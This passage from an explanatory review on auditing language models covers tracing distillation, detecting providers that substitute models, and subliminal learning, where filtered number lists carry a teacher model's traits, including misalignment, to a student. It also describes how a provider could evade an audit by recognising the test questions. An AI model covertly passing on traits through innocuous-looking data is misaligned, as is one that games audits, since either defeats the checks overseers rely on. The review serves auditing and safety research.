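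- Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than choosing among them. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for this using students of other teachers, then removed the true teacher from the candidates. The method wrongly accused another model in 5 of 19 cases.

A formatting habit can suggest that one model learned from another. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, for example, use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's answers with ASCII codes, then measured how much less probable this made the answers for another model, relative to that model's earlier version. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models that had learned from o1, and at most 0.037 for nine that probably had not. They treat the difference as a cue rather than proof because the test used only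 100 prompts.

### Shared habits without copying

Two models can become alike by training on the same data, without either learning from the other. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. An auditor who saw only their answers might wrongly conclude that one had copied the other.

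A model fine-tuned on another model's answers picks up its style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies' text apart 98.9% of the time. The experiment measured only how recognisable the text was, so it gives no evidence that the copies also acquired Llama's or Gemma's values.

Similarity between two models' answers also doesn't show which model, if either, influenced the other. In another test, Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training and recorded which of the others the classifier chose for that model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text. These results show which model was most similar, but they don't establish that Grok's developer used ChatGPT's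 output.

Release dates and earlier versions can help show which of two similar models influenced the other. Rawat and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was closer to DeepSeek-R1's style than its preview version had been, and DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two QwQ releases, so distillation is plausible. The case of OpenAI's GPT-OSS is much less clear. Its answers appeared closest to those of DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, but DeepSeek-R1 itself showed signs of influence from o1, another OpenAI model. GPT-OSS also had no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They present all these cases as preliminary.

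Even strong evidence that a model learned from ChatGPT's text wouldn't show that its developer collected that text directly from ChatGPT. Most of the stories in OLMo's fine-tuning data, for example, come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. A model trained on a dataset like this can pick up another model's habits even if its developer never sent that other model a request.

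## Checking commercial services with one-word questions

A customer who buys access to a language model sees only its answers and its advertised name. The provider could run a different model under that name, and the customer would have no direct way to find out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, whether it is deliberate or accidental. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a lower-precision copy, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model.

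The classifiers that recognise models from ordinary answers need thousands of examples from each candidate model. Customers need a cheaper test that they can repeat often, and researchers have tried tests based on short passages of text and on single words.

### Comparing an endpoint with public weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run them and compare the results with a commercial endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character. The test then computes

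$$D=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\bar{k}_{PQ},$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average between two of the endpoint's answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average between one of each. Suppose these are 10, 14 and 9 characters. Then $D$ is 6, whereas identical distributions would give 0 on average. To allow for luck, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference model and records how often $D$ comes out as large.

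In laboratory tests with ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Only two providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization, but all its endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses, and the company did not see the results before publication.

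The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from the reference model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. That doesn't mean Perplexity was running another model. Its answers were less varied than the reference model's, which could result from a different sampling setting.

### Resold access to closed models

Only the developer can run a closed model's weights, so the reference answers have to come from the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this approach on "shadow APIs", which resell access to such models without disclosing how they obtain it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, the tool that identifies models from their replies to eight queries.

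LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. At two services, for example, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the endpoint ran the model it claimed to run, and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

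Not all 11 mismatches look like fraud. LLMmap matched one endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. A provider has no financial reason to substitute a more expensive model, so these may be errors by LLMmap.

Even after a correct match, a customer could not rely on Google's test results. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. It also gave less harmful answers to one type of attack designed to bypass its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause of these differences.

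### A census of one-word answers

Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* uses much shorter answers. In July 2026, he reported giving 165 models sold through OpenRouter ten trivial tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, in each of four languages. He collected about 326,000 answers for less than $35 of his own money.

For the typical combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71% of answers. The median entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. A uniform choice from 1 to 100 would have 6.64 bits. Asked for a number in that range, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. Jang and colleagues had also found that Llama 3.3 favours 53 and that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours 47. A favourite can therefore persist from one version to the next, so a single question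 is a poor way to tell versions apart.

Bruckner combines the 40 questions (ten tasks in four languages) into a test modelled on fingerprint and face recognition:

1. **Enrolment.** The auditor asks a trusted deployment of the model each question about 15 times at temperature 1 and stores the distribution of answers.
2. **Comparison.** The auditor asks the suspect endpoint the same questions, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each one, and averages the results.
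3. **Threshold.** The auditor accepts the claimed identity if the average is below a chosen limit.

The limit has to allow for chance differences between samples. For example, if a model picks heads half the time, two samples of 15 answers might contain nine and six heads, which gives a divergence of 0.03. These differences are larger for questions with more possible answers.

| Comparison | Median distance |
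|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

To measure accuracy, Bruckner compared one half of each model's answers with the other half, which gave 165 genuine trials. Comparing every model with each of the other 164 gave 27,060 impostor trials. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. The test would therefore reject about 12 genuine trials and accept nearly 2,000 impostor trials, many of which may involve closely related models.

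The audit still works fairly well with fewer questions. The equal error rate was 23.3% with one question, 10.6% with eight and 9.5% with 16. An audit with 16 questions takes 240 requests and costs at most a few cents, so a customer could run one every day. If few providers cheat, though, most of the alarms will be false.

### Why the headline error rate is a best case

Both halves of a model's answers came from the same collection and the same mix of providers, whereas a real auditor usually compares a trusted deployment with someone else's, possibly months later.

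Bruckner could test the effect of changing providers because OpenRouter sends requests for some models to several companies. When the reference came from a different provider, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880, so a genuine pair would look less alike than an impostor pair 12% of the time, up from 2.9%. The 0.880 figure is the better guide for a customer checking a reseller. Some of the drop may be due to a few providers contributing few answers, since small samples make distances look larger.

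He did not measure drift over several months. He also did not test reworded questions, although the paper's conclusion calls the method robust to paraphrase. That is a reasonable hope, because the four languages already vary the wording, but Jang and colleagues found that rewording can considerably change the spread of a model's answers.

### What the answers reveal about a model's family

Bruckner also tested whether the answers reveal where a model came from. For each of 163 models, he found the most similar other model and guessed that the two belonged to the same family. The guess was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% both by chance and by always guessing Qwen, the largest family.

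| Family | Models in the census | Share of the family recognised | Share of guesses for the family that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |

A resemblance to GLM is therefore stronger evidence of family than a resemblance to Qwen, because half of the models whose nearest neighbour was a Qwen model were not classed as Qwen. Some of these may have Qwen ancestry that their developers don't advertise, but other matches are probably mistakes. The method worked on Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model. Its three nearest neighbours were all DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308.

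### A proprietary model that matched Qwen

The most striking anomaly was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Bruckner's test could not distinguish it from the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507. The distance between the two was 0.141, almost exactly the typical distance between two samples from one model.

Before Bruckner's paper appeared, Writer had given a different account of the model's origin. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company states that Palmyra X5 is "not dependent on or derived from any model" and has 456 billion parameters, about 50 billion of them active at a time. The Qwen model has 235 billion, with 22 billion active. If these figures are right, the endpoint can't simply be the Qwen model under another name, unless it was serving something other than Palmyra X5. Writer does not seem to have replied publicly to the paper.

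The release dates also complicate a simple explanation. AWS's *Writer Palmyra X5* dates the model's release to April 2025, while the "2507" in the Qwen model's name refers to July 2025. The original Palmyra X5 therefore can't descend from that version of Qwen, although the two could share an ancestor. OpenRouter's *Writer: Palmyra X5* lists a release date of January 2026, so the endpoint Bruckner tested may have run a later update.

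Shared training data is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues found that two unrelated base models became hard to tell apart after fine-tuning on the same dialogues. Writer says it generated synthetic training data with an internal model but doesn't say how it built that model. *Announcing Palmyra Mini* describes the base models for some of the company's small models as having Qwen architecture, but this has no direct bearing on Palmyra X5.

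The match could also be a coincidence despite the small distance, because the census contains 13,530 pairs of models, and an unrelated pair among that many could match by chance. Because the Qwen weights are public, an auditor could check this pair with Gao and colleagues' test, which uses longer text. OpenRouter lists only one provider for Palmyra X5, so an auditor couldn't compare it with a second deployment there.

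### A Llama model that no longer resembled Llama

The second anomaly is that Bruckner's census did not detect a known relationship. NVIDIA made Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but in the census it was closer to Qwen models, at a distance of 0.303, than to any Llama model. That distance is unusually small for two different models, but more than twice the typical distance between two samples from one model.

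NVIDIA's documentation suggests why. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5*, the company removed or replaced parts of the original network, trained the resulting smaller network to imitate it, then applied several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other models generated the training answers. NVIDIA doesn't name them for this version, but according to its *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, Qwen models generated about 29 million of the roughly 30 million examples in an earlier dataset from the same series.

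If the newer data was similar, the model probably picked up Qwen's habits from it. Nobody has tested this by training a copy without the Qwen examples. The case does show that a model's lack of resemblance to Llama is poor evidence that it doesn't descend from Llama.

### The same model at different providers

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of deployments in which two providers offered a model under the same name. In ten pairs (29%), the distance between the deployments exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. He says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, but the figures don't support that.

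Only 5% of different-model pairs are closer together than the 5th percentile, so a pair just above it is still more alike than almost 95% of different-model pairs. The ten pairs are therefore as far apart as some pairs of different models, but not necessarily farther apart than the typical distance of 0.463. OpenAI's and Microsoft Azure's versions of GPT-4, for example, were 0.392 apart. The most extreme pair, Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, exceeded the typical distance, at 0.716.

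The ten pairs are still a practical problem, because an auditor who set the threshold at the 5th percentile would reject all of them even if both providers were honest. Bruckner presents his findings as statistical differences rather than accusations, and suggests updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as harmless causes. Azure and OpenAI may also have been serving different dated versions of GPT-4.

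He looked for one form of caching, in which a provider replays a stored answer instead of generating a new one, but found no sign of it. Such caching would make the answers identical and unusually fast.

Incorrect sampling settings are another common cause. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the developer of the Kimi models traced many complaints about odd benchmark scores to these settings and responded by enforcing a fixed temperature in its own service's reasoning mode. The developer also found widespread differences between its official service and other providers' versions.

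Bruckner did not contact the companies before publishing, on the grounds that his findings were not security flaws. He released the raw data so that they could check or dispute his results, and offered to include their clarifications in later versions of the paper.

### Partial substitution and evasion

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the term dilution for diverting only some requests to a cheaper model, and describes the endpoint's answers as a mixture,

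$$Q_\epsilon=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the advertised model's distribution, $R$ is the substitute's, and $\epsilon$ is the share of diverted requests.

Bruckner's average distance is not sensitive to this. Suppose the advertised model always answers 47, the substitute always answers 53, and the provider diverts 10% of requests. The divergence from the advertised model is then only 0.05, while the threshold at Bruckner's equal error rate is above 0.3. An auditor who looked at the individual answers would notice the 53s, but most questions don't separate two models so cleanly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore uses 16 models from ten families to test how accurately an auditor can estimate the diverted share.

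A provider could also recognise the audit questions and send only those to the advertised model. Bruckner argues that this would be difficult because an auditor can reword the questions endlessly and mix them with ordinary requests. However, an auditor who rewords a question needs new reference answers unless the rewording leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, and Bruckner has not tested whether it does.

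### Models that reason before they answer

Bruckner excluded every endpoint whose hidden reasoning could not be turned off. Mixing direct answers with answers given after reasoning could make models look similar only because they both reason.

He could not rely on providers' descriptions to decide which endpoints to exclude. Some flagship chat endpoints used about 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer but showed no reasoning. He excluded these too, because he could not confirm that the model had answered directly. In other cases, providers ignored the instruction to turn reasoning off, and he discarded the 2,486 answers that included visible reasoning.

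His error rates therefore don't apply to models that always reason, which include many that customers would most want to check. These models' answers may still be distinctive, since the reasoning model in Coronado-Blázquez's survey chose far from uniformly. An auditor could collect new reference answers that models give after reasoning, but would have to match the amount of reasoning as well as the model.

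Audits would also cost more. If each of 240 answers used 1,000 hidden tokens at $10 per million, an audit would cost $2.40 instead of a few cents. That is affordable for an occasional check but expensive for hourly monitoring of many endpoints.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services show users. A trusted auditor holds secret information for checking whether a summary came from the advertised model. The method works only if the service shows summaries.

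A provider could also cut costs by running the advertised model but having it reason less than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for this, since the service could still pass a test of the model's identity.

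## Number sequences written by models with a planted trait

One-word questions can help identify a model. Researchers have also tested whether arbitrary outputs can reveal a disposition directly. They planted a known trait in a model, had it write lists of numbers, and looked for the trait in those lists. They mostly failed to find it, but a second model trained on the numbers can acquire the trait.

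### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. Take a chat model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, and give one copy a system prompt that tells it to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers. A typical request gives a few numbers and asks for up to ten more, with no other text.
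3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same chat model, the student, on the remaining requests and answers. The student never receives the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published study. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, gave that answer 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on almost any data can shift a model's answers to open questions about favourites, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out. The student also picked up the preference when the teacher wrote code or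 worked through maths problems instead of continuing lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which tends to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still became more likely to give harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and led to a correct answer. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, but students of the control teachers did not. This result matters more to an auditor than the owl result because the disposition is dangerous.

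The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The Nature paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore gives the condition as the teacher and student having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

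### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and a teacher share their initial weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version for language models uses the same symbols as the theorem about border inputs. The shared weights are $\theta$, and the teacher's weights are $\theta+\varepsilon h$. The student starts at $\theta$ and takes one step, with learning rate $\eta$, towards the teacher's probabilities for the next token. To a close approximation, the step is

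$$\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h,$$

and its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$h^\top\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h\;\ge\;0.$$

The expression after $\eta\,\varepsilon$ is a variance, so it can't be negative. At temperature 1, it is also the quantity that determines how easily an auditor can detect a small change from one answer. The student learns nothing about the change from text on which it is completely undetectable. Training on any other text moves the student towards the teacher, even if the text consists only of numbers.

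The result rests on three assumptions:

- The teacher and student have the same initial weights.
- The teacher's change and the student's step are both small enough for a linear approximation.
- The student learns by ordinary gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the error.

The owl experiment falls well outside these conditions. The student takes many steps and trains only on sampled numbers, which give the right direction on average but with a lot of noise. A teacher with a system prompt also has the same weights as the student, so there is no change $h$ for the student to follow. The theorem makes the effect less mysterious, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, or that the student will acquire the teacher's preference for owls rather than some other part of its behaviour.

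Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits even though its training included neither pictures of digits nor the teacher's scores for them.

### Trying to see the trait in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues read many of the number lists and found no sign of the trait. They also tried asking language models to classify the lists and using in-context learning, in which a model receives many examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither worked reliably. Cloud told Scientific American, in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the model that wrote the numbers can't distinguish them better than chance.

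In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filters might have missed meaningful references to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested a version of this concern with ordinary sentences. Each teacher, a GPT-4.1 nano model told to love a particular animal, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. Compared with control students, students of the dolphin teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and students of the eagle teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains were only 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6-point gain for owls was not statistically significant.

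Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A control student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant increase, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. Subtle differences in meaning may have survived the filters, but to explain the increase they would have to outweigh the open insults.

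The trait is probably hard to see because the link between an animal and particular numbers has little to do with meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the link depended on learned associations, such as cats and their nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the average gain in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of this test and don't claim that noise is the sole cause. If the link is largely accidental, lists from a teacher that prefers lions need not resemble lists from one that prefers tigers, and an observer has no general rule for recognising either.

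A student model trained on the lists picks up the trait that readers miss, partly because it starts with the same accidental links as the model that wrote them. Training also adds up tiny biases over thousands of lists, while a reader sees a few at a time.

### The replication in open models

Nobody can rerun the original GPT-4.1 experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of those models. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, therefore repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered answers. The replication supported the original claim, but the strength of the effect varied greatly:

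- Politicians produced a stronger effect than animals. A Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student of the Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%.
- Some preferences moved the wrong way. Qwen students became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.
- Opening moves in chess also carried preferences, but less strongly than numbers did.
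- Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait or task.

The training could also disrupt a student's answers more generally. Qwen control students gave a valid answer to the animal questions about 99% of the time, but students of animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. Most of the invalid answers were neither clear choices nor refusals.

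van der Weijden and colleagues compared the numbers written by a panda-loving Qwen teacher with those from an ordinary Qwen model. Both distributions had sharp peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, and the peaks were in the same places. The peaks are therefore a habit of Qwen and not a sign of pandas. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a teacher's lists from the control's had an area under the ROC curve of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

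The two sources could still differ statistically. If the classifier's slight advantage is real, and each list provides independent evidence, averaging its scores over 1,000 lists would distinguish them about 99% of the time. But as with FLIPS and the political prompts, an auditor would need labelled lists from the panda teacher and could then recognise only that teacher.

Counting the numbers also misses any signal in their order or in how they depend on the request. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much of the signal the frequencies carry. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then replaced all the numbers in an ordinary model's answers with random draws from those frequencies. These artificial lists transmitted 40–92% of the preference in Pythia-160M, a small base model, and 5–36% in OLMo-1B.

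Earlier studies of larger chat models, including Qwen, found that shuffling numbers between answers sharply reduced the effect. Most of the signal in those models therefore seems to depend on where each number appears, which would explain why the panda teacher's number frequencies looked normal.

### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how a list of numbers can transmit a preference.

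Zur and colleagues argued in 2025 that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A language model computes the scores of all its tokens from one internal vector, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so it can't adjust every score independently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that raising the probability of "owl" in one model also raised that of "087". Putting "087" in the prompt could also make the model favour owls. A teacher model that favours owls might therefore write "087" slightly more often, and training a student model to do the same might raise its preference for owls.

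Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still passed to students when the training data included no entangled tokens. Preferences also passed when the teacher didn't sample its numbers randomly. The researchers traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the rare points in a list where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. When they excluded these tokens from the student's training, the effect mostly disappeared.

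A divergence token is probably similar to a border input. A system prompt about owls should only slightly change the logits for a number, so it can usually change the top-ranked number only where the top two numbers were already close. But knowing where the signal is doesn't explain how learning a few unusual digits makes a student model like owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of that step. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured how the owl-style system prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training shifted the student's. For each trait, the two shifts pointed in similar directions. They then intervened on both models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B:

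- Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it express the preference more often.
- Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the trained preference.
- Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented transfer to a student.
- Numbers from a model that had the teacher's vector but no system prompt did transmit the preference.

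These interventions are stronger evidence than a resemblance between the vectors would be. The theory also partly predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students developed stronger preferences for those whose vectors worked well on an untrained model (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not come to prefer those animals. The theory can also explain why the teacher and student must share a model, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors.

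Hadley and Gultepe dispute this explanation for teachers with a system prompt. When they created a teacher by adding a cat vector to its activations, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as that vector. Students of teachers prompted to love cats showed no such shift, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Training a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed.

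The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams derived their vectors. Blank and colleagues used the prompt that expressed the preference, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats." The vector for loving cats may differ from the vector for cats as a subject. This doesn't explain why directly trained vectors failed, but the teams also mostly used different models. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector does not account for the whole effect even in Qwen.

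The three explanations are partly compatible. The signal could appear in the data at divergence tokens, and some students could learn a steering vector from it.

### A love of cats or the subject of cats

In the usual experiment, a student that names cats might have acquired the teacher's love of cats or just a tendency to mention them. Amjith and colleagues distinguished between the two by also training students of teachers that hated cats. The table shows how often the students named cats.

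| Model | "What animal do you love?" | "What animal do you hate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-loving teacher | 42% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-hating teacher | 39% | 20% |

Students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher did. The 20% average rate of naming cats as a hated animal comes almost entirely from one of three students, which did so in 60% of its answers. The other two did so less than 1% of the time.

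The teacher's attitude did affect the results for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. An auditor who sees a student praising cats can infer that cats were prominent in the teacher's instructions, but not necessarily that the teacher liked them.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

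Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on training the student with LoRA, whose rank limits how complex the change to the weights can be. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B students named a wolf after training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt. The untrained model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

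| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

With the training prompt, the preference was strongest at an intermediate rank. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely. With the other two prompts, the rates hardly varied with rank and were similar in students trained with other prompts, so they may mostly reflect how each prompt affects Qwen's choice of animal.

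Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to individual words. When they applied the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they applied it everywhere except at that word, most of the preference disappeared. The student had in effect learned to prefer cats when the prompt said it was Qwen. A student can also acquire a preference when the system prompt is empty, but the preference then depends on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

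Later experiments contradict the claim that the effect requires LoRA. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, noted that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, low ranks transmitted the preference from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results only as the data grew towards a million examples.

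Training high-rank students on the same 10,000 lists 40 times produced a weaker preference than training on 25,800 different lists twice. This fits the divergence-token theory, because repeating a list adds no new divergence tokens.

In a study that appeared in October 2026, Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, but with a much higher learning rate than the usual training method requires. They then varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows their results for Pythia-160M. A run counts as successful if the student's preference was higher than every control student's.

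| What the teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared initial weights, though it is far weaker. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves only that shared initial weights are sufficient under certain conditions. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the student worse at ordinary language.

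Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining. They found that the ability to transmit a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. For example, numbers from the checkpoint at step 85,000 affected later checkpoints more than that checkpoint itself. Numbers that don't affect one student may therefore still contain a signal that affects another.

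Together, these studies show that LoRA is not the cause, although training settings make a large difference. We can't tell from the original GPT-4.1 results how much LoRA matters, because OpenAI did not disclose how its service fine-tuned models. Even with the later results, an auditor who trains a student with one system prompt and tests it with another could easily miss a strong preference.

### Using a trained student as a test

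Suppose an auditor suspects that a service runs Qwen2.5 7B with a hidden system prompt that promotes a politician. The auditor could collect 10,000 lists of numbers from the service, train a copy of Qwen on them, and ask the copy about politicians. The replication suggests that this could work, although none of these studies tested a commercial service. The auditor would need to be able to fine-tune the service's exact starting model, or one very close to it, which would rarely be possible for closed models.

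To interpret a positive result, the auditor needs a control student trained on ordinary numbers from the same model. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends also training students of teachers with several other traits and testing every student for every trait. If all the students become fonder of dragons, the training itself is probably the cause, but if only the dragon-loving teacher's student does, its data must have carried information about dragons. Testing many traits also makes it harder for researchers to report only the ones that worked.

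A null result is much weaker evidence because transfer can fail for many reasons. The rank or learning rate may be wrong, there may be too few lists, or the prompts may not match. For example, Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. The lack of an effect in Ministral may also depend on the settings, since the replication used only one rank and one learning rate.

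Asking questions can also fail to reveal a preference. In one of Feng's training runs, the student almost never named cats in its answers for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" was rising steadily. The sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the change did not yet appear in the text. An auditor with white-box access should therefore measure the probability directly.

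Suppose the test detects 40% of planted traits and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the trait had a 50% chance of being present beforehand, a positive result raises that to 89%, while a null result lowers it only to 39%. The auditor could make a null result more informative by first planting a similar trait in a copy of the model and confirming that the same procedure detects it. However, the dolphin trait transferred strongly in Gisler and colleagues' experiment and the owl trait did not, so detecting one trait doesn't guarantee that the procedure would detect another.

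The auditor also has to know which trait to ask about. A student that has acquired a preference for owls may not show it in answers about politicians, so researchers have developed ways to recover an unknown trait from the data or from the student's weights.

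## Recovering an unknown trait from unrelated data

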